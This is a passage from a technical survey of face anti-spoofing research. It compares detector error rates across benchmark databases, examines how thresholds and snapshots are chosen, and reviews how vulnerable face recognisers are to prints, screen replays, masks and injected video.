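The figures for SSDG, FLIP and I-FAS come from *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, by Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 pretrained image models and built their own baseline on one of the best, DINOv2 with registers. DIME is also a pretrained model, trained on 20 million face images to reconstruct how two pictures of the same person differ. TAR-FAS, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intuition to Investigation*, is a language model that can call image-analysis tools.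 The table also includes SA-FAS, the method of Sun and colleagues. The AUC is the chance that a random live face gets a better score than a random attack, and it does not depend on a threshold.

| Detector | HTER, unseen Replay-Attack | AUC, unseen Replay-Attack | Average HTER, all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG-R | 11.71% | 96.59% | 11.29% |
| SA-FAS | 6.58% | 97.54% | 7.83% |
| FLIP | 4.25% | 99.07% | 3.01% |
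| I-FAS | 3.22% | 98.48% | 1.33% |
| Baseline of Feng and colleagues | 9.81% | 96.70% | 7.63% |
| DIME-L | 3.94% | 99.11% | 5.43% |
| DINOFAS | 17.25% | 86.05% | 9.09% |
| TAR-FAS | 0.43% | 99.86% | 1.30% |

A method's average error does not reliably predict its error on Replay-Attack. DINOFAS has the lowest average in its own paper's comparison, which omits SA-FAS and FLIP, but on Replay-Attack it does worse than SSDG, which is six years older. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a simpler version, DINOv3 with light fine-tuning and an ordinary classifier. Its average error was higher than that of DINOFAS, at 10.85%, but its error on Replay-Attack was lower, at 8.87%. Their additions to this version cut the error on MSU-MFSD from 13.33% to 3.75% but nearly doubled it on Replay-Attack.

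I-FAS has a lower HTER on Replay-Attack than FLIP (3.22% versus 4.25%) but also a lower AUC, so the apparent improvement may come from the choice of threshold.

Replay-Attack has also become more useful as training data. Feng and colleagues trained their baseline on only Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD, and it had an HTER of 8.29% on CASIA-FASD. The 2013 detectors trained on Replay-Attack alone had HTERs of 48% to 61% on the same database. The improvement is recent, as Feng and colleagues list a version of SSDG at 31.89% in the same test as their baseline.

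### Who chooses the threshold and the snapshot

These numbers are less comparable than they look in a single table. A network passes through its training data many times. Each pass, or epoch, changes the detector slightly, and researchers can save the result as a snapshot. Sun and colleagues point out that papers, following SSDG, conventionally report the snapshot with the lowest error on the test database. A company can't choose a snapshot this way because it doesn't have labelled examples of the attacks it will face.

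They therefore also reported the average over the last ten epochs. The results on unseen Replay-Attack changed drastically:

| Detector | HTER, best snapshot | HTER, last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SA-FAS | 6.58% | 11.48% |
| SSAN-R | 8.88% | 35.39% |
| SSDG-R | 11.71% | 22.84% |
| PatchNet | 13.40% | 29.75% |

SSAN-R falls from second place to last. Sun and colleagues concluded that the problem was "far less-solved than expected", which seems right, though their rule may be too harsh because a network can overfit its training databases by the final epochs. A developer could use the error on held-out videos from those databases to decide when to stop earlier. A fair figure for SSDG is probably between 11.71% and 22.84%, but accounts of progress usually start from the lower figure.

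Feng and colleagues set their threshold at the equal error rate (EER) on the test database, which Idiap's protocol does not allow. Their half total error rate (HTER) of 9.81% is therefore the EER on that database. A threshold set on the training databases would probably have given a higher error.

Yu and colleagues chose DIME's snapshots and thresholds using only held-out data from the three training databases, which makes DIME-L's 3.94% the most credible of the low figures for unseen Replay-Attack. They applied the same rules to several general-purpose image models, the best of which, DINOv3-L, had 13.37%. But they copied the published figures for specialised rivals. One of these rivals, BIB-FAS, had 3.95%, and the difference from DIME-L is meaningless because one more wrong rejection would add 0.25 points even if the test used all 200 of Replay-Attack's real accesses.

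Ibrahim and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's index on the "corresponding validation split". Youden's index is 1 − FAR − FRR, or 1 − 2 × HTER, so this threshold gives the lowest possible HTER on that split. They do not say whether the split came from the training databases or from the one under test. If it came from the database under test, the 17.25% makes the method look better than it is.

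### One training database, eleven tests

The four databases are similar, since in each one volunteers pose for a camera and the attacks are prints and screens. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained only on CelebA-Spoof, a large collection with ten kinds of attack, and tested on eleven other databases, some of which contain masks.

TAR-FAS first makes a quick classification, then re-examines the image and can call tools that zoom in, find edges, look for the repeating patterns of a screen, or compute LBP codes. To teach it to use these tools, Zhang and colleagues had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write worked examples for about 16,000 images. They then rewarded it for correct answers, with a bonus for using a variety of tools. The tools seem to help, since the average HTER over the eleven databases was 10.63% with only the zoom and 7.54% with all of them.

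| Trained on CelebA-Spoof only | HTER, Replay-Attack | Average HTER, eleven databases |
|---|---|---|
| TAR-FAS | 5.75% | 7.54% |
| I-FAS | 9.15% | 11.30% |
| FLIP | 25.67% | 18.73% |

The individual results for TAR-FAS range from 0% on CASIA-FASD to 17.97% on a mask database, with 14.45% on OULU-NPU. Zhang and colleagues describe their metrics without giving a rule for choosing the threshold. Their table also has errors for ROSE-Youtu. For three rivals, including FLIP, it lists HTERs of 69% to 81% alongside AUCs above 71%, which is mathematically impossible. The averages do not appear to include the faulty figures.

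All three methods did much worse on Replay-Attack here than in the four-database benchmark, where FLIP's error rate was 4.25% and TAR-FAS's was 0.43%. Replay-Attack was left out of training both times, so the error rate on it depends heavily on which other databases the detector was trained on. More varied or more realistic training data does not always help. DINOFAS had an HTER of 9.12% on Replay-Attack when Ibrahim and colleagues trained it only on SynthASpoof, a database of synthetic faces, and 17.25% when they trained it on three databases of real people.

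Replay-Mobile is not in the four-database benchmark or among the eleven test databases, so there is no comparable figure for its perfect same-database scores.

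## Tests against whole recognition systems and newer attacks

An attack detector is useful only if the attacks would fool the face recognition system without it. The detector's error rate doesn't measure this, because a print that the system would have rejected anyway counts as much as a convincing one. In 2012, Chingovska and colleagues therefore also required that a database contain attacks "capable of penetrating unprotected face recognition systems" and that its makers publish the scores an ordinary recogniser gives those attacks.

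### The 82% test

Replay-Attack's enrolment videos make such a test possible. It has three steps:

1. The recogniser learns each person's face from the enrolment videos.
2. Researchers compare the real accesses with the right person's model and with everyone else's. This gives scores for genuine users and for impostors, meaning people who claim another name but show their own face. The threshold goes at the EER on the development set.
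3. Researchers present each attack under the name of the person it shows and count how many score above the threshold.

Chingovska and colleagues used a face recognition system based on a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method from before neural networks became standard. The system divides the face into small blocks and measures how much better the claimed person's model fits them than a model of faces in general. It accepted just over 82% of the attacks.

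The threshold is set without using the attacks, as it would be in a login system whose designers never considered them. But the victims posed for the attack pictures, so a picture from the internet might fool the system less often.

### Judging recogniser and detector together

In *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (2014), Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel repeated the test on Replay-Attack with four recognisers. GMM is again a Gaussian mixture model, and ISV is a version of it that corrects for changes between recording sessions. The other two, LGBPHS and GJet, use Gabor filters.

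| Recogniser | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 91.5% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 88.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 95.0% |
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 92.6% |

All four recognisers are excellent by the usual standards, but each accepted about nine attacks in ten. The Gaussian mixture model did worse than in 2012, presumably because the set-up differed, so the 82% figure depends on more than the videos.

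A stricter threshold would stop more attacks and reject more genuine users. How strict it should be depends on how common attacks are, which varies from place to place. Chingovska and colleagues put this into the calculation with a weight, ω:

FARω = ω × SFAR + (1 − ω) × FAR

SFAR is the share of attacks that the recogniser accepts. FAR here is the share of impostors it accepts, unlike the FAR of an attack detector. The weight ω runs from 0 to 1 and can stand for the expected share of attacks among all illegitimate attempts. It might be low at a supervised airport gate and high for a phone. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections matter equally, the threshold is set on the development set, where FARω equals the share of genuine users rejected. HTERω is the mean of these two rates on the test set.

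At its original threshold, GJet has an HTERω of 0.26% when ω is 0. If half of all illegitimate attempts are attacks (ω = 0.5), the same threshold gives a FARω of 47.6% and an HTERω of 23.9%. Resetting the threshold for the new ω lowers the HTERω and also changes how the recognisers rank. GJet accepted the most attacks when the threshold was set without counting them, but the fewest once they had a substantial weight.

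Even so, Chingovska and colleagues considered all four recognisers unacceptably vulnerable at every value of ω. They then combined each recogniser's score with the scores of three attack detectors, based on LBP, LBP-TOP and motion. No combined system accepted more than 6% of the attacks, even with ω at 0, and HTERω never exceeded 4.1%.

Adding the detectors made ISV less accurate when there were no attacks. Its HTER on genuine users and impostors rose from 0.08% to at least 0.8%. By this measure, the unprotected recogniser was the better choice for a system that almost never faces attacks.

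The 6% also comes from training and testing on the same database. The same three kinds of detector had done little or no better than chance when trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD, so a combined system would probably also lose much of its protection on CASIA-FASD.

### Why a better recogniser can be easier to fool

Neural networks soon replaced these recognisers. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested three of them (VGG-Face, LightCNN and FaceNet), along with ISV and ROC-SDK, a commercial product from Rank One Computing. They set each recogniser's threshold at the EER on the development set, again without using attacks. They reported the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR), the ISO name for the share of attacks accepted, which measures the same thing as SFAR.

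| Recogniser | HTER, Replay-Attack | Attacks accepted, Replay-Attack | HTER, Replay-Mobile | Attacks accepted, Replay-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 0.0% | 95.0% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| VGG-Face | 0.0% | 98.2% | 1.3% | 95.4% |
| ROC-SDK | 1.8% | 89.5% | 3.8% | 91.5% |
| ISV | 0.2% | 92.2% | 7.9% | 92.0% |

FaceNet was the most accurate recogniser and accepted 398 of Replay-Attack's 400 test attacks. A system with a recogniser like that depends almost entirely on its detector to stop attacks.

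Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that more accurate recognisers are more vulnerable, as the TABULA RASA project had already suggested. A plausible reason is that a good recogniser is trained to disregard changes in lighting, camera and angle so that it still gives the right person a high score. The faded colours of a print and the glow of a screen are similar changes, and nobody had trained these networks to treat them as signs of an attack.

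A poor recogniser can look safe because it rejects many genuine users along with the attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which would accept only 0.1% of impostors in the development set. On Replay-Mobile, ISV then accepted 14.8% of the attacks but rejected 50.1% of the genuine attempts.

The evidence that more accurate recognisers accept more attacks is weaker than the evidence that recognisers are vulnerable. The three networks accepted more attacks than ISV and ROC-SDK, but ISV made twice as many errors as ROC-SDK on Replay-Mobile and still accepted slightly more attacks. ROC-SDK also failed to process some images, perhaps because it screens out poor ones, which would stop attacks regardless of its accuracy. The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The interval for FaceNet on Replay-Mobile is 99.6% to 100%, but it is based on 1,920 attack samples that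 are not independent, since they come from 192 videos of 12 people.

On Replay-Mobile, both recognisers accepted more of the replays on the monitor than of the prints. VGG-Face accepted 99.7% of the replays and 91% of the prints, and ISV accepted 96.8% and 87.2%. Replay-Mobile's image-quality baseline also did worst on monitor videos, so adding that detector would have helped least against the attacks these recognisers accepted most often.

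### From photographs to masks

After two teams achieved a 0% error rate in the 2013 competition, the organisers asked for a database with more realistic attacks, such as 3D masks. Chingovska and colleagues wanted it to keep Replay-Attack's three-way split and enrolment data.

*Spoofing in 2D Face Recognition with 3D Masks and Anti-spoofing with Kinect* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013) presented the 3D Mask Attack Database (3DMAD), which Idiap released the same year. It has 255 ten-second videos of 17 people, recorded with Microsoft's Kinect sensor, which captures colour and depth together. Each person recorded two sessions of real accesses, two weeks apart. In a third session, one operator wore a rigid, full-colour resin mask of each person, with holes at the eyes and nostrils. The cost of the masks limited the number of people.

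As the organisers had asked, 3DMAD puts different people in its training, development and test sets (7, 5 and 5) and uses the first session for enrolment. Erdogmus and Marcel also ran the 2012 test with ISV as the recogniser. ISV accepted 65.70% of the mask attacks, though it accepted some masks much more often than others.

They also reported that the share of illegitimate attempts accepted rose from 1.06% to 13.99% when masks were counted together with ordinary impostors. This figure is easy to misread because it depends on the number of people in the test set. Each of the five test people can play impostor to four others, so there are four impostor attempts for every mask attempt, and 13.99% is the average of 1.06% and 65.70% in that proportion. With 20 people in the test set, the same recogniser and equally good masks would have given about 4%. The parameter ω solves this problem by letting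 the user choose the proportion.

By two measures, the masks were weaker attacks than photographs and screens. ISV accepted a smaller share of them than of the attacks in Replay-Attack, where it accepted over 92%. The masks were also easier to detect. A detector using LBP and LDA had an average HTER of only 0.95% on 3DMAD's colour images and 1.27% on its depth images, while a simpler version had 17.17% on Replay-Attack. The comparison is rough, because 3DMAD has sharper video and even lighting, and its detector averaged each video before deciding. The masks did lack the flatness that some detectors rely on. Erdogmus and Marcel also expected detectors of blinking or movement to fail, since there is a live person behind the mask, but they did not test any.

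Silicone masks are flexible and can look more like skin. Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel (2018), in *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks*, introduced the Custom Silicone Mask Attack Dataset (CSMAD), with masks of six people at about $4,000 each. It has 88 videos of 14 live people and 160 of masks, either worn or on a stand, under four kinds of lighting. One camera recorded colour, near-infrared and depth, and another recorded heat. The team tested the three neural networks from 2017 and compared the results with those for prints and screens in Replay-Attack, Replay-Mobile and MSU-MFSD combined:

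| Recogniser | HTER on CSMAD | Silicone masks accepted | Prints and screens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 22.6% | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 3.3% | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 3.9% | 57.9% | 97.0% |

Here the most accurate recogniser accepted the fewest attacks, the reverse of what *Deeply Vulnerable* had concluded. Both results could be true if the quality of the copy matters. A better recogniser gives a photograph a higher match score because it records the victim's actual face, but it may detect errors in a mask, which is a sculptor's likeness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise suggested that the masks were less realistic than the prints and screens. With six masks, though, one unusually good or bad likeness could change all these figures.

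CSMAD also has separate enrolment data, but the dataset was too small for a three-way split. The team set each threshold on the same data it used for the results, which Idiap's own protocol for Replay-Attack was meant to prevent. *Custom silicone Face Masks* (Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between Idiap and the Norwegian university NTNU, extended the work to commercial recognisers, using eight masks.

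### Adding other kinds of camera

Masks are easy to tell from faces in CSMAD's thermal images. Idiap pursued this idea with the Wide Multi-Channel presentation Attack database (WMCA). *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (George, Mostaani and colleagues, 2019) describes the database, which was recorded in colour, depth, near-infrared and thermal channels at the same time. The attacks are prints, replays, mannequins, glasses, and paper, silicone, rigid and transparent masks.

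George and colleagues argued that ordinary colour video may not be enough to detect good masks, and that an attacker would find it harder to imitate a face in four channels at once. For example, a screen can reproduce a face's colours but is flat, and a mask with the right shape can be at the wrong temperature. Their detector started from LightCNN, one of the recognisers that had proved very vulnerable. They retrained only its early layers, which respond to simple features, and fed it all four channels. The detector had an ACER of 0.3% on WMCA.

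That result again comes from training and testing on the same database, so it is weak evidence about performance on new masks or cameras. It also depends on extra sensors of the kind Replay-Attack's makers wanted to avoid. Like the earlier databases, WMCA has fixed data splits and public code, but some of its attacks don't fit the 2012 test because they are meant to hide the attacker's identity, not to imitate a particular victim. These attacks succeed when the recogniser finds no match.

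### Masks from other groups

Newer databases use cheaper masks and more people. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a database made with 28 stretchable nylon masks, each printed with a face. It contains 3,760 images of 100 live people and 51,218 images of the masks, worn by people or fitted on mannequins, all taken with an iPhone 11 Pro.

They tested five existing detectors without further training. Each detector came in four versions, each trained on a different three of the databases OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack and CelebA-Spoof. For masks worn over the face, the average EER ranged from 1.95% for the best detector, CF, to 17.41% for the worst, GACD. GACD's error varied widely with the choice of training databases, with a standard deviation of 20.82 points across its four versions, larger than its average.

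Even the 1.95% is lenient, because an EER takes its threshold from the test data. Manasa and colleagues also tested only detectors, so their results don't show whether the masks would fool a recogniser. The live participants are all Asian, but some masks show white or African faces, so the dataset can't have real videos of everyone on the masks. Without those videos, nobody can repeat the 2012 test in full.

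Masks can be easier to detect than screens. In the eleven-database test of Zhang and colleagues, TAR-FAS had an HTER of 2.09% on CASIA-SURF 3DMask and 3.48% on HKBU-MARs, both mask databases, compared with 5.75% on Replay-Attack. It did much worse only on a third mask database, HiFiMask. Mask attacks vary widely in quality, as do replay attacks, which have used screens as different as an iPhone 3GS and a full-HD monitor.

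### Standards, products and injected video

Replay-Attack influenced later research. Idiap reused parts of its design in its own mask databases, and Manasa and colleagues trained their detectors on its videos 13 years after its release. Its influence on standards is harder to establish. The ISO's IAPMR is the same quantity as the SFAR that Chingovska and colleagues used in 2014, but they took SFAR from earlier work, so the resemblance doesn't show that the standard borrowed from Idiap.

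Most of the evidence on products concerns expected interest rather than installed detectors. SecureIDNews quoted Sébastien Marcel as expecting banks, post offices and makers of mobile devices to be interested in TABULA RASA's research.

Certification differs from benchmarking, even when both use the measures of ISO/IEC 30107-3. To learn how secure a product is, a laboratory has to attack the product itself, using the product's camera, recogniser and threshold. A developer can use Replay-Attack to compare detectors, but an APCER of 0% on its videos does not directly measure the security of a phone with a different camera.

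In an injection attack, the attacker feeds video straight into the software in place of the camera's signal. The ISO definition of a presentation attack, which George and colleagues quote, covers only attacks presented to the equipment that captures the face, so it excludes injected video.

A computer-generated face video played on a tablet in front of the camera is a replay attack, and the screen may leave the usual traces. If the attacker injects the video instead, there is no screen or paper to detect. Replay-Attack and Replay-Mobile contain no injected video, so neither database can measure how well a detector would identify it.
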